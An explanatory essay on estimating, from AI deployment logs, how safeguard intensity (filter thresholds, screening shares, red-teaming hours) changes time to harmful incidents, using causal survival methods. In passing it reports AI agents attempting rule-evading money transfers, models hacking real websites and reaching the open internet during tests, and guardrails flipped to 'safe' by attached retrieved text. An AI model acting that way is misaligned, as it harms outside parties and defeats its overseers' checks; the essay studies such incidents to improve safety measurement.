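# Estimating from deployment logs how the intensity of AI safeguards changes the time until harmful incidents

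## The question and the basic concepts

Companies add safeguards to the AI systems they deploy. A filter blocks suspicious requests before they reach the model, a second model checks the answers before users see them, and testers attack the system to find its weak points (red-teaming). Most safeguards can run at different strengths. A filter's threshold can be raised or lowered, and a red team can spend ten hours on a system or a thousand. An operator choosing between filter settings would like to know how much longer deployments would run without a harmful incident if the filter were stricter.

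The operator's logs record each deployment's settings, its traffic and the dates of any incidents. Directly comparing deployments that had strict filters with those that had loose ones can be misleading, because operators don't assign filters at random. They give a loose filter to a bot that answers questions about opening hours and a strict one to an agent with access to customers' bank accounts. If the strictly filtered deployments have more incidents, that may be because they were more dangerous to begin with, and the filters may still be working well.

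Doctors who give the largest doses to the sickest patients produce the same kind of record. Economists and epidemiologists have spent decades developing methods for analyzing such records. These include dose-response methods for continuous treatments, which estimate what would happen if everybody received a given dose, for any dose on a scale. Whether these methods work on AI deployment logs depends on a few assumptions, which make sense only once the quantities involved are defined.

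### What a log records

The dose, written A, is the *intensity* of a safeguard, meaning how strongly the operator applies it to a deployment, on a continuous scale. A capital letter stands for the value a deployment actually received, and a lower-case a for any value one might ask about. The *deployment context*, X, includes the recorded features that may affect both intensity and risk, such as the users, the domain, the tools the system can call, the traffic and the model version. An *incident* is a harmful event of a kind that the analyst fixes in advance, whether or not anyone detected it when it happened. The *time to incident*, T, runs from a defined start to the first incident and can be measured in requests instead of months. For instance, *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (2025) measures how many answers to a prompt one has to sample before an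 unsafe one appears.

The data should include deployments without incidents as well as those with them. Jiang and Colditz (2026), in *Do AI Agents need Preventive Care?*, point out that incident reports with no defined population at risk give neither rates nor valid comparisons. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) gives the example of conversational AI and self-harm. The estimated number of incidents rose between two periods, but use rose much faster, so the systems seem to have become safer per use.

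The *survival probability* at time t is the probability that a deployment has had no incident by then. The *hazard* is the rate of incidents at time t among deployments that have had none so far. Hernán and Robins (2024) show how to calculate survival from hazards in *Causal Inference*, a textbook of epidemiological method. The probability of going a year without an incident is the product of the probabilities of getting through each month, given no incident in the earlier months. If the hazard is constant at h per month, the survival probability after t months is exp(−ht) in continuous time, so a hazard of 0.03 per month leaves about 70% of deployments free of incidents after a year.

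Most deployments in a typical log will have had no incident by the time they shut down early or the analyst exported the data. For these, we know only that T exceeds the time under observation. This is called *censoring*, and when harms are rare it can affect nearly every observation. For example, *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds* describes a model that produces an unsafe answer once in a million samples, while the budget allows ten samples per prompt.

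Censoring also makes a simple count of survivors underestimate survival. Hernán and Robins imagine a study in which 90% of people survive the first month, observation then ends for a random half of the survivors, and 90% of those still under observation survive the second month. Two-month survival is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, but counting only the people known to have survived both months gives 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.9, or 40.5%. The standard Kaplan–Meier estimator avoids this error. It computes each month's hazard among those still under observation, then multiplies the resulting monthly survival probabilities.

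### What would have happened at another intensity

Suppose a customer-service bot ran at intensity 0.5 and had its first incident after seven months. To know how a stricter filter would have changed that time, we would also need to know how long the bot would have gone without an incident at, say, intensity 1.5, which nobody can observe because it ran at 0.5.

Statisticians write T(a) for the time to incident if the intensity were a. For this bot, T(0.5) is seven months and T(1.5) is unknown. These times are called *potential outcomes*, and every deployment has one for each intensity on the scale. Hirano and Imbens (2004), in *The Propensity Score with Continuous Treatments*, call the collection a unit-level dose-response function. A log shows at most one point on this function, at the intensity the deployment received, and censoring can hide even that point.

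So the effect on a single deployment is out of reach. The average over many deployments may not be, and the thing to aim for is the *dose-response curve*

S(t; a) = P(T(a) > t),

the survival probability at time t if every deployment ran at intensity a. This is easy to mistake for P(T > t | A = a), the survival probability among those deployments that happened to run at intensity a. If the operator drew intensities by lottery, the two would be the same. They come apart when context influences both the intensity chosen and the risk of an incident, and the resulting distortion is *confounding by context*.

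Hernán and Robins give a real example of this problem from medicine. They follow 1,629 smokers, some of whom quit, for ten years. At the end, 76.2% of the quitters were alive, compared with 82.0% of those who had not quit. The quitters probably differed from the others at the start, so we can't conclude from the raw difference in survival that quitting increased the risk of death.

### An invented example

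A made-up set of deployments shows how far off the direct comparison can be. Half are low-risk, with a monthly hazard of 0.02·exp(−a), and half are high-risk, with a monthly hazard of 0.20·exp(−a). The safeguard works equally well for both, since raising its intensity a by one unit multiplies the hazard by exp(−1), about 0.37. Greater intensity therefore lowers the rate of incidents and lengthens the time to an incident in every deployment.

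The operator gives high-risk deployments stronger safeguards. Intensity is normally distributed in both groups, with a mean of 0.5 for low-risk deployments and 1.5 for high-risk ones, and a standard deviation of 0.5 in each. An analyst who sees only intensities and incidents, and compares survival after 12 months, gets the "observed" column below. The "causal" column is S(12; a).

| Intensity a | High-risk share at that intensity | Observed 12-month survival | Causal 12-month survival |
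|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 2% | 77% | 44% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 79% | 55% |
| 1.0 | 50% | 66% | 66% |
| 1.5 | 88% | 63% | 77% |
| 2.0 | 98% | 73% | 85% |

From a = 0.5 to a = 1.5, observed survival falls from 79% to 63%, while the causal curve rises from 55% to 77%. The sign is wrong, and by a wide margin. (Statisticians know this kind of reversal as Simpson's paradox, and cybersecurity data show it too.)

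At intensity 0.5, 86% of low-risk deployments and 23% of high-risk ones last the year. At 1.5, these figures rise to 95% and 59%. Half of all deployments are low-risk, so the causal curve weights the two groups equally at every intensity, which gives (86 + 23)/2 ≈ 55% at 0.5 and (95 + 59)/2 = 77% at 1.5. The direct comparison instead uses the mixture of deployments observed at each intensity. That mixture is mostly low-risk at 0.5 and mostly high-risk at 1.5, so the result falls from 79% to 63%.

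Observed survival rises again between 1.5 and 2.0 because nearly everything at those levels is high-risk, so the mixture has almost stopped changing. An analyst who plotted the observed column might conclude that moderate filters backfire and very strict ones work, which is false in this example.

The operator asked about time rather than percentages. The area under a survival curve up to 12 months gives the average number of incident-free months in the first year, called the restricted mean survival time. On the causal curve, it rises from 8.7 months at a = 0.5 to 10.5 at a = 1.5, a gain of about one and three-quarter months. On the observed figures, it falls from 10.6 to 9.6, so the same filter seems to shorten the average incident-free time by a month. The size of the gain depends on the 12-month cut-off. Over an unlimited horizon, the extra unit of intensity would raise a low-risk deployment's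 average time to its first incident from 82 months to 224, but no AI deployment log is anywhere near that long.

A single hazard ratio is not enough to describe the effect on the group, because the group's ratio changes over time. In the example, the ratio is 0.37 for each deployment. Even if the operator assigned intensities by lottery, which would remove confounding, the ratio of the group hazard at intensity 1.5 to that at 0.5 would start at 0.37 and rise to 0.56 by month 12, although the filter had not weakened. By then, most of the high-risk deployments at the lower intensity have had their first incident and left the comparison. They make up only 21% of the deployments remaining at that intensity, against 38% at the higher one, which makes the stricter setting look less effective than it is.

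*How hazard ratios can mislead and why it matters in practice* (Dumas and Stensrud, 2025) lists this built-in selection as one of three standard complaints about hazard ratios. The second is that reporting a single ratio assumes the ratio is constant over time. The third is non-collapsibility, meaning that the ratio for a whole population can differ from the ratio in every subgroup even without confounding. The paper also notes that some statisticians still defend hazard ratios, and clinical researchers use them routinely. Hernán and Robins offer a compromise that suits this problem well, which is to estimate hazards, because they are often easiest to model, and then convert them into survival curves before comparing anything.

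### The five premises

We can compute the causal column in the example because we know how its data were generated. Inferring S(t; a) from the observed times in a real log requires five assumptions.

- The dose is well defined, meaning that deployments with the same recorded intensity have the same safeguard in every respect that matters for incidents.
- There is no spillover, meaning that the intensity in one deployment does not change the time to an incident in another.
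- There is no unmeasured confounding, meaning that among deployments with the same recorded context, the choice of intensity has nothing more to do with how soon an incident would come.
- Censoring is unrelated to risk given intensity and context, meaning that the end of observation carries no hint of how close a deployment was to an incident.
- There is overlap, meaning that every kind of context has some chance of receiving every intensity under comparison.

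Jin, Gilbert and Hudson (2024), in *A class of nonparametric methods for evaluating the effect of continuous treatments*, state a version of all five for exactly this combination of a continuous dose and a censored time to an event. Given the premises, the curve equals something one can estimate from data:

S(t; a) = E[S(t | a, X)].

The formula takes the survival probability at intensity a within each kind of context, then averages over the contexts of all deployments, not just those that ran at a. This extends the half-and-half averaging from the example to any number of contexts. Another method gets the same curve by reweighting the deployments using a propensity score, which measures how likely a deployment with a given context was to get the intensity it got.

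The premises differ a great deal in how far data can test them. One can partly check overlap by searching a log for high-risk deployments that ran at low intensity. Hernán and Robins are blunt that data can't confirm the premise of no unmeasured confounding. Checking it would require the time to incident at intensity a for deployments that ran at some other intensity, and those times don't exist. Recording more features of the context makes the premise more plausible, but no number of features makes it testable. If an operator's staff set filters partly on a correct but unrecorded hunch that a certain customer was trouble, the formula above will return a plausible but wrong curve. As Jin and colleagues note, the curve still measures an association between dose and survival with the recorded context held fixed, which is useful but doesn't answer the operator's question.

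### Origins of the methods and their use on AI logs

The dose-response methods come largely from economics. Imbens (2000), in *The role of the propensity score in estimating dose-response functions*, extended the propensity score from yes-or-no treatments to treatments with many levels, and Hirano and Imbens then extended it to continuous doses. They tested the method on 237 winners of a Massachusetts lottery, with prize size as the dose and later earnings as the outcome. Although the lottery assigned prizes at random, about half of the winners did not answer the survey, and winners of larger prizes were less likely to answer. Among those who did, prize size was therefore correlated with age, sex and past earnings. Deployment logs can be biased in the same way if operators keep poorer records for some safeguard intensities than for others.

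Epidemiology supplied many of the methods for handling censored times, along with the habit of asking which patients got the treatment and why. Work like that of Jin and colleagues combines the two. They developed their method for questions such as how the level of an immune marker affects the risk of infection, and applied it to two trials of an antibody against HIV. When the dose is continuous, hardly any two people share exactly the same level, so an estimate at one level has to use data from people at nearby levels. Dividing the scale into bins avoids this problem, but the cut-offs are arbitrary and some statistical power is lost.

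As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have applied these methods to AI deployment logs to estimate how a safeguard's intensity changes the time to an incident. The components such a study would need exist, but separately.

*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026) applies time-to-event analysis to AI agents. It follows agents for up to 20 steps and fits survival curves and a hazard model, where the event is an agent ending the episode by making a claim. Because the study is a controlled experiment, it avoids the confounding that makes deployment logs hard to analyze.

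Jiang and Colditz come closer to this question. They gave 200 agents built on nine models the same 18 tasks in a sandbox and analysed the logs as an epidemiologist would analyse a cohort. Agents that had opened unneeded files in their task folder had 1.96 times the odds of later exploring outside it, after adjustment (95% interval 1.08 to 3.55). However, the exposure was the agent's own behaviour, not a safeguard, and they note that deployed agents may behave differently.

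Work on real incidents has mostly used cruder comparisons. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) takes 17 events in the history of self-driving cars, such as fatal crashes and new regulations, and compares the reported risk in the six months before and after each. The weakness is plain in the entries for March 2018, when an Uber test car killed somebody and Uber suspended its testing. Both events get the same fall of 0.68 standard deviations, since they share the same months, and a before-and-after comparison cannot say which of them was responsible, if either was. (After correction for multiple comparisons, the fall is well within what chance would produce.)

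The closest study in both data and method is Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, which used two public collections of real chatbot conversations to estimate whether users leave after a model refuses a request. It combines a propensity score with a model of the outcome, much as a study of safeguards would. But the treatment is a yes-or-no refusal and the outcome is whether the user sends another message, so the study measures neither the intensity of safeguards nor the time to an incident. Continued use clearly fell in seven of the 13 model-and-dataset combinations with enough data for a precise estimate, by roughly 3 to 17 percentage points.

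Kireyev's results for one older open model, Koala-13b, show confounding by context in real AI logs. Users whose request the model refused were 21 percentage points less likely to continue than other users. After adjustment, the gap was 3 points, and the interval included zero. Refusals cluster on risky prompts, and people who send risky prompts tend to leave early whatever the model answers. The same adjustment changed the estimate far less for early versions of GPT-4, so operators cannot apply a standard correction to a raw comparison instead of doing the analysis.

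Kireyev also had an advantage that most operators will lack. Chatbots choose their words partly at random, so the same model sometimes refuses a prompt and sometimes answers a nearly identical one, which makes refusals of such prompts close to random. Other refusals were more predictable. Llama-2-13b-chat refused 68% of risky prompts, often with near certainty, which left too few comparable answers for a precise estimate. When a risk team sets a filter threshold by hand after looking at the deployment, the choice is even less random.

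## What the intensity of a safeguard is

In the invented example, one extra unit of intensity cut every deployment's hazard by the same factor, because the example defined a unit that way. Real logs contain thresholds, percentages, rule counts and timesheets. One of these can serve as the dose only if an operator can set it to a chosen value and that value means the same thing in every deployment.

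VanderWeele and Hernan (2011), in *Causal inference under multiple versions of treatment*, give the requirement of a constant meaning an exact form. They separate a treatment from the version in which a person gets it, such as surgery from the surgeon who performs it. For deployments, write T(a, k) for the time to incident at intensity a in version k. The requirement is then

T(a, k) = T(a, k′)

for every deployment and any two versions k and k′ of the same intensity. Versions may differ in ways that have no effect on incidents. Two filters that differ only in how they treat images are the same dose for a bot that handles only text, but perhaps not for one that accepts photographs.

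### Thresholds, traffic shares and rule counts

A filter's *blocking threshold* is the risk score above which it stops a message, so a lower threshold means a greater intensity. Operators can set the threshold directly, but its effect depends on the model that produces the scores, and vendors replace those models. OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model*, from September 2024, describes a new classifier with scores calibrated to reflect how likely a message is to belong to a harmful category. After such a change, a threshold of 0.7 may not block the same messages as before. OpenAI warns developers that they may need to recalibrate rules built on its scores as it upgrades the model.

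Other vendors offer named levels, such as None, Low, Medium and High on Bedrock, Amazon's service for running AI models (AWS, *Configure content filters for Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*). Operators can choose different levels for prompts and responses, and can set the filter to detect harmful content without blocking it (AWS, *Block harmful words and conversations with content filters*). A log entry of "High" may therefore refer to a filter that blocks nothing.

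The *share of traffic screened* is a good measure of intensity if the operator picks the screened requests at random. If the filter stops 80% of the harmful requests it screens, screening a random 20% of traffic lowers the hazard by 0.8 × 0.2, or 16%. But most operators would screen the riskiest traffic first. If the riskiest 20% of requests cause 90% of incidents, screening those lowers the hazard by 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%, even though the recorded dose is still 20%.

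The *number of active rules* is a worse measure, because adding "one rule" requires choosing which rule to add. *Constructed measures and causal inference* (2020) calls a variable like this, which many different interventions can set to the same value, a composite exposure. Research on cybersecurity suggests how much the choice can matter. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* (2024), a review of 18 studies of security controls, concludes that how an organisation implements a control matters more than whether it has the control. In one of the studies, requiring a second proof of identity at login reduced the risk of compromise for Microsoft accounts by 99%. In another, by the insurance broker Marsh, the same control had the weakest association with fewer insurance claims of the eleven controls tested, while organisations that hardened their systems were 5.58 times less likely to claim. The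 Marsh study tested controls one at a time, so confounding may explain part of the gap. Still, a firm that replaced one of these two controls with the other would have the same number of controls and could have a very different risk.

### Why red-teaming hours are the hardest case

Red-teaming prevents incidents only if the testers find a weakness, somebody fixes it, and the fix reaches the deployment. Suppose two deployments each have ten weaknesses, and each weakness adds 0.01 to the monthly hazard. Both operators log 200 hours of testing, which uncovers eight of the ten weaknesses. One operator fixes all eight, which lowers the hazard to 0.02 and gives a 79% chance of a year without an incident. The other fixes only one, so its chance is 34%, hardly better than the 30% it would have had with no red-teaming.

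Real weaknesses also differ in how much they matter. The cybersecurity review cites an estimate that attackers ever exploit only about 5% of known software vulnerabilities, so a team could fix most of what it finds and miss the few holes that lead to incidents. (Hours also pile up simply because a deployment survives, which creates a separate bias.)

No published study appears to have measured how the time to an AI incident depends on red-teaming hours. The nearest evidence concerns patching, the repair of known flaws in software. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* ranks the speed of patching as the second most effective of the interventions it compares. One insurer found that policyholders with a single unresolved critical vulnerability were 33% more likely to file a claim. Firms that patch quickly are probably better run in other ways too, so the figure may overstate the effect of patching.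 The figure is still consistent with the idea that finding a flaw gives little protection until the flaw is repaired.

It helps to distinguish the effort an operator spends on a safeguard, the setting the operator chooses and the protection the safeguard achieves. Effort is measured in hours or money. A setting is a choice such as a threshold or the share of traffic screened. Protection is the proportion of harmful attempts that the safeguard stops in a given deployment. Operators control effort and settings directly, but they can only influence protection, because it also depends on the deployment.

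Protection is an appealing measure of dose because it is closest to what we care about. Epidemiologists have argued over whether a similar measure, body weight, has a well-defined effect. *Does Obesity Shorten Life?* quotes the claim that studies of obesity and mortality lack a well-defined treatment, because diet, exercise and surgery might bring a person to the same body-mass index but lead to different chances of death. It disputes the claim because the difficulty of measuring obesity has no bearing on whether obesity has a well-defined effect. The dispute matters less to an operator, because even if 90% protection has a well-defined effect on the time to an incident, someone still has to work out which setting would produce it.

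So the setting is usually the best choice of dose, with the safeguard's other options held fixed or recorded. A possible compromise is to run a standard set of attacks through each deployment and adjust its threshold until the filter catches, say, 90% of them. Operators could act on this dose, and it would be more comparable across deployments than a raw threshold, but it would depend heavily on the attacks in the set. *No Free Lunch With Guardrails* (Kumar, Birur and colleagues, 2025) scored Microsoft's Azure filter on several attack collections, using a 0-to-1 measure that penalises both missed attacks and false alarms. The filter scored 0.816 on one collection and 0.010 on another.

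Red-teaming hours could become usable in a similar way if the operator standardized the rest of the process, for instance by repairing every serious finding within a week. Without such a rule, the number of findings repaired is a better record of the safeguard than the number of hours.

### When one dose covers several interventions

Many logs will contain several versions of the same dose. An estimate from such a log can still have a causal meaning, but that meaning may be narrower than the operator expects.

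Suppose two teams run equally many, equally risky deployments. The first team sets its filter to High in 80% of its deployments and uses it to block. The second sets its filter to High in 20% of its deployments and uses it only to detect. At High, 90% of blocking deployments go a year without an incident, against 60% of detecting ones. The first team runs 80% of the deployments at High, so the survival observed at High is 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 60% = 84%. If every deployment moved to High and each team kept using its filter the same way, only half the deployments would block, and survival would be 75%.

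An analyst has to adjust for the team to get the 75%. This is easy to overlook because the teams' deployments are equally risky and the team affects incidents only through the filter. VanderWeele and Hernan prove that, in general, adjustment must include anything that influences both the dose and the version, even if it affects the outcome in no other way. After this adjustment, the analyst doesn't need to know which version each deployment had.

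But the 75% reflects the teams' current habits. An operator who switched everything to High and made sure that it blocked would get 90%. *Formulating causal questions and principled statistical answers* (2019) limits the causal reading to settings where the versions occur in the same proportions as in the data. The average can even mislead about which level to use. VanderWeele and Hernan point out that when one treatment does better than another on average, some rarely used version of the second may still do better than every version of the first.

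If the log doesn't record which version of a safeguard was running, two methods can partly make up for it. Yoshikawa and Kawano (2026), in *Identification and Estimation under Multiple Versions of Treatment*, estimate differences between unrecorded versions with a mixture model, which infers the hidden groups from patterns in the data. They support the method with numerical experiments. *Sensitivity Analysis of the Consistency Assumption* (2025) more cautiously reports an interval for the effect, using a parameter that accounts for hidden versions. For AI filters, recording the version is much easier than using either method, because "block" or "detect" is a configuration field that the operator can save with every change.

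### The same setting at different strengths

Safeguards with identical, fully recorded configurations can still differ in strength. Many guardrails (filters around a model) are themselves language models, and their verdicts depend on all the text they read. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested this with retrieval, a common technique in which a system looks up documents and attaches them to the user's question. Five guardrail models judged 6,795 harmful queries, first alone and then with five harmless Wikipedia passages attached. Adding the passages flipped the verdict in 10.9% of cases on average, ranging from 3% to 24% across guardrails. For 1,569 safe queries, the verdict flipped in about 14% of cases on average.

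Most flips were from "unsafe" to "safe". On harmful queries, 72% of flips turned a correct verdict into a wrong one, compared with 33% on safe queries. The same filter will therefore tend to be laxer in a deployment where it reads retrieved documents. A single retrieved passage was enough to cause many of the flips. When She and colleagues told the guardrails to ignore retrieved text, three of the five flipped less often, but for four of the five, a larger share of the remaining flips were errors. Guardrails that check a model's answers flipped in 8.4% of cases on harmful queries, and the rate depended on which model had written the answer. These results come from benchmark queries and one collection of documents, so the rates in live traffic could be quite different.

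I don't think this rules out the threshold as a dose.

An operator can still set the threshold, and each deployment has a definite time to incident at each value, but the effect of a given value varies between deployments. If the log records whether a deployment uses retrieval and whether the guardrail reads the retrieved text, both belong in the context X, and the analyst can let the effect of the threshold depend on them. The resulting curve describes the mix of deployments in the log, so an operator who plans to add retrieval to half its bots next year should reweight the curve to the new mix before relying on it.

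### What a stricter setting does to users

Stricter filters also stop harmless messages. In the comparison by Kuamr and colleagues, Amazon's Bedrock filter scored 0.922 on the attack collection and Azure's scored 0.010, but on a set of harmless prompts Bedrock scored only 0.112 and Azure 0.995. The researchers work for a company that sells one of the guardrails they ranked, and they compared different products rather than one product at several settings. Some results were exceptions to the trade-off. For example, GPT-4o with a detailed prompt scored above 0.97 on both sets, though it took more than a second per message, while Azure took less than a tenth of a second.

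These benchmark scores don't show how people react to the safeguard. Kireyev's chatbot data suggest that some users leave after a refusal. Others may rephrase, and even a strict filter has ten chances to fail if an attacker tries ten wordings. Changing the setting therefore changes which requests the safeguard later receives.

Suppose a strict filter stops no harmful requests but drives away a fifth of users, harmful and harmless alike. The monthly hazard falls from 0.05 to 0.04, and the chance of going 12 months without an incident rises from 55% to 62%. Incidents come later only because there are fewer users, and the risk per request hasn't changed. If the fifth who leave are all harmless, the monthly hazard stays at 0.05 and the risk per request rises by about a quarter.

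The context X should describe a deployment as it was before the operator chose the setting. Traffic in month six, for example, is partly a result of the filter, so adjusting for it would remove some of the effect the operator wants to estimate. That traffic is still worth recording because it helps distinguish a filter that stops attacks from one that drives users away.

### Coarse, noisy and capped records

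Bedrock's four levels give four survival probabilities at each time, with no values between them. The step from Low to Medium may not equal the step from Medium to High, so the shape of a smooth curve through levels numbered 0 to 3 would depend on the numbering. Imbens's version of the propensity score for treatments with several levels fits this case better than methods for continuous doses.

Even on a finer scale, many deployments may be at exactly zero because the safeguard is off. *Two-stage Estimation for Causal Inference Involving a Semi-continuous Exposure* (2025) addresses a similar problem with alcohol, since many people drink none. It separates the effect of any exposure, at a stated reference dose, from the effect of a larger dose among the exposed. For a filter, these would be the effect of switching it on at a screening share of, say, 20%, and the effect of raising that share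 above 20%.

Random error in the recorded dose usually makes an effective safeguard look weaker than it is. In the simplest linear case, the estimated slope is the true slope multiplied by the share of variance in the recorded dose that is not error. *Nonparametric Estimation of the Continuous Treatment Effect with Measurement Error* (2022) cites a US nutrition survey in which error made up more than 75% of the variance in recorded fat intake. With that much error, the estimated slope would be less than a quarter of the true one. The paper develops a method for estimating the dose-response curve despite this kind of error. *Methods for adjusting for covariate measurement error in flexible modelling* (2026) reports that error generally flattens and straightens curved relationships, though its effects are not uniform. If incidents become rare above a certain level of screening, the estimated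 curve might not show it.

Sorting the doses into bins doesn't correct for measurement error. *Simulation-free extrapolation for misspecified models induced by categorizing an error-prone continuous covariate* (2025) explains that error moves units across the cut-offs and so changes the comparison between categories. Errors in deployment logs also may not be random. If a filter set to screen half of all traffic falls behind during busy periods, when attacks also cluster, the gap between the recorded and the actual dose is related to risk. Corrections for purely random error don't cover that case.

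Sometimes the log gives only a lower bound on the dose. A red-teaming campaign may have reached 80 hours and still be running when the analyst exports the data. Wu and Cui (2026), in *Learning the Average Dose-Response Function with a Right-Censored Treatment*, handle this problem when the dose is the length of a treatment. Their method gives a complete record more weight if a dose of that size was likely to be cut off. For an incomplete record, it averages over the final doses that are still possible, given the lower bound and the context. The method needs models of the outcome, the dose and when observation ends, and the estimate is consistent if any two of them are right. In simulations with about 37.5% of doses incomplete, dropping the incomplete records gave badly biased curves even with 8,000 observations. The new method had little bias, and after a correction for smoothing, its 95%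 intervals contained the true value close to 95% of the time.

Wu and Cui's estimator would need more work before it could handle incidents. Its outcome is an average measured when treatment ends, rather than a time to an event that can itself be censored. A deployment log also records incidents while the final dose is still unknown. Wu and Cui note that their estimator remains consistent in such settings but does not use those outcomes.

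The method also requires every dose to have some chance of being recorded exactly. A form whose top box reads "100 hours or more" fails this requirement because the log never shows an exact figure above 100. An analyst can still estimate the curve up to 100 hours and report one survival probability for all deployments in the top box, which averages over the hours they received.

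## What counts as an incident and how time to it is measured

An operator needs to define the outcome as carefully as the setting that serves as the dose. The outcome, T, is the time until the first incident, so the operator has to decide what counts as an incident, when to start counting, and whether to count days or requests. These choices can change whether a filter looks protective or harmful.

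### Attempts, harms and mixtures of harms

Many logs mix harm that occurred with attempts that a safeguard stopped. Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, measured the two separately. They gave language models tools to move money in a simulated bank and a rule against transferring more than $1,000 at a time or splitting a larger sum to get around the limit. In one set of runs the software blocked forbidden transfers, and in another it let them through. On requests that required some arithmetic first, the open model Llama 3.1 attempted a forbidden transfer in 82% of the runs with blocking and completed a forbidden transfer in 41% of the runs without blocking.

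An analyst who merged the two sets into one log and counted every recorded violation as an incident would find 82 incidents per hundred runs with the block on and 41 with it off. The block would seem to double the number of incidents, even though it stopped all 82. An operator who wants to know how long deployments go without harm should count only completed transfers.

Yu and colleagues may be right that the gap between 82% and 41% is a sign that blocked actions can hide a lot of misbehavior. But the gap doesn't measure how much harm blocking prevents, because the 41% comes from runs in which the software blocked nothing. Attempts are still worth logging because they show how much a safeguard has to block.

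The time to an incident should also be measured separately for each kind of harm. Suppose a chatbot gives offensive answers at a rate of 0.09 per month and leaks customer data at a rate of 0.01. A stricter filter cuts the offensive answers by 90% and does nothing about the leaks. If both count as incidents, the combined rate falls from 0.10 to 0.019, a drop of 81%, which would mislead an operator who cares mostly about leaks. Counting only the first incident makes the problem worse, because a deployment leaves the analysis after its first offensive answer and any later leak goes uncounted.

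The analyst also has to choose the unit for which time to first incident is measured. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* (September 2026) describes safety tests at Anthropic in which its model Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website in four runs. These count as four first incidents if the unit is a run, but only one if it is a model. For the operator's question, the natural unit is whatever the operator chooses a safeguard setting for, which will usually be a deployment.

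### When the clock starts

Time to an incident should be measured from when the operator sets the intensity. Suppose bots launch in January and get a strict filter in March. Measuring from January counts two months in which the strict filter wasn't running as time under that filter. Worse, any bot that had an incident in January or February is left out of the strict group, so the group contains only bots that had already gone two months without one.

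Logs sometimes start after launch. If an operator begins keeping them six months in, they omit the deployments that had already failed and shut down. In the running example, 93% of low-risk deployments and 48% of high-risk ones at intensity 0.5 survive their first six months, so a group that was evenly split at launch would be about two-thirds low-risk when logging began. An analyst who knows the launch dates can still estimate the hazard from month six onward, but cannot estimate survival from launch unless other deployments have records that start earlier.

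### Days or requests

Two invented bots show how much the time scale matters.

| Bot | Requests per day | Days to first incident | Requests to first incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal help desk | 500 | 400 | 200,000 |
| Public shopping assistant | 20,000 | 100 | 2,000,000 |

The help desk went four times as long as the shopping assistant without an incident when measured in days, but only a tenth as long when measured in requests. If the shopping assistant had the stricter filter, an analyst would be inclined to think that strictness does harm when working in days and that it helps when working in requests.

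If each request has a small probability p of causing an incident and a deployment serves n requests a day, its hazard is about n × p per day. A bot with a low p can still have an incident early if n is large.

Adding the bots' earlier traffic to the context X removes most of the conflict between measuring in days and measuring in requests, because the analyst then compares deployments that were about equally busy when the operator chose the setting. The two scales can still give different results if the filter changes the traffic. In the earlier case of a filter that stopped nothing but drove away a fifth of users, harmful and harmless alike, incidents came later in days but after the same number of requests. Days are the right scale for an operator who wants to know how soon they will have to handle the next incident, while requests are better for finding out whether the filter stops harm.

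Neither requests nor calendar time is a perfect scale for measuring time to an incident. One request to an agent may set off hundreds of actions, any of which could do damage, so counting actions may make more sense for agents. But a new attack method that spreads online reaches every deployment on the same day, however many requests each has served.

Measuring time in requests also changes the censoring. If the analyst exports the data after 100 days, observation ends at 50,000 requests for the help desk and at two million for the shopping assistant, so busy deployments are observed for many more requests than quiet ones. If busy deployments also attract more determined attackers, the point at which observation ends is related to risk, and the analyst needs to include traffic in X even to estimate an ordinary survival curve.

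### Deployments that end before any incident

It is reasonable to assume that censoring is unrelated to risk when it happens only because the analyst exported the log on a certain date, but not when operators take a bot offline because it has started to behave strangely.

Suppose that ten of 100 similar bots would each cause an incident within a month if left running. Their operators notice warning signs in eight of the ten and shut them down. The remaining 92 bots have two incidents, so the monthly risk estimated from the log is about 2%, although it would have been 10% without the shutdowns. If the operators who choose strict filters also watch their bots most closely, this makes strict filters look better than they are. An analyst can adjust for warning signs only if the log records them, and it may omit some, such as a concern raised in a phone call.

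Laboratory studies can be designed to avoid this problem. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds* sets the number of answers to sample from each prompt before sampling begins, using only the prompt. The paper notes that changing this number in response to the answers would invalidate its method. Shutting down a bot after a bad week creates the same statistical problem, though it may be the right decision.

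A retired bot can't have an incident, so statisticians call retirement a *competing event*. Suppose incidents occur at a constant hazard of 0.03 per month and operators retire bots at a constant 0.05 per month, for reasons unrelated to risk. After a year, 23% of the bots have had an incident, 39% have been retired without one and 38% are still running. Treating retirement as censoring instead gives 30%, the share that would have had an incident if nobody had retired a bot.

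The choice between these figures matters when the safeguard affects retirement. Suppose a stricter filter prevents no harm but annoys customers so much that the retirement rate triples to 0.15 per month. The share of bots with an incident in the first year drops from 23% to 15%. Fewer incidents do occur, but only because customers give up on the product. The 30% figure doesn't change, because the filter does nothing for a bot that keeps running. An operator should look at both figures and at the retirement rate itself. A model upgrade raises a similar issue, because the deployment continues but the system under observation has been replaced.

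### Incidents that surface late

Suppose an AI agent breaches a government data portal in June, and the government doesn't hear of it until September. T should be measured to the June date. An analyst who exports the government's records in August will record the portal as free of incidents. An analyst who exports them in October and uses the date of notification will date the incident about three months late.

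Late discovery makes the most recent part of any log look too safe. Suppose the delay between an incident and its discovery follows an exponential distribution with a mean of three months. If incidents happen at a steady rate, the log will contain only about 15% of those from the last month before the export and about 75% of those from the last year. Dropping the most recent six months and keeping the six before them raises the share to 94%, but discards half the year's data. Analysts who know the distribution of delays can correct for late discovery, but they can learn that distribution only from incidents that someone eventually discovered.

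Some incidents are found only when somebody reviews old logs. The commentator Zvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, notes that Anthropic did not notice its models hacking real websites during tests until events at OpenAI prompted a large review of old transcripts. That review found three incidents. Rep. Casar's office, in the US House of Representatives, then wrote to ask whether Anthropic could affirm that these three, out of 141,006 runs reviewed, were the only ones. The later scan of 481 million transcripts identified four models that had reached the open internet, but the difference between the two counts means little because one is of incidents and the other of models. The question from Casar's office applies to any log, since a log may show no incidents only because nobody has looked for them yet.

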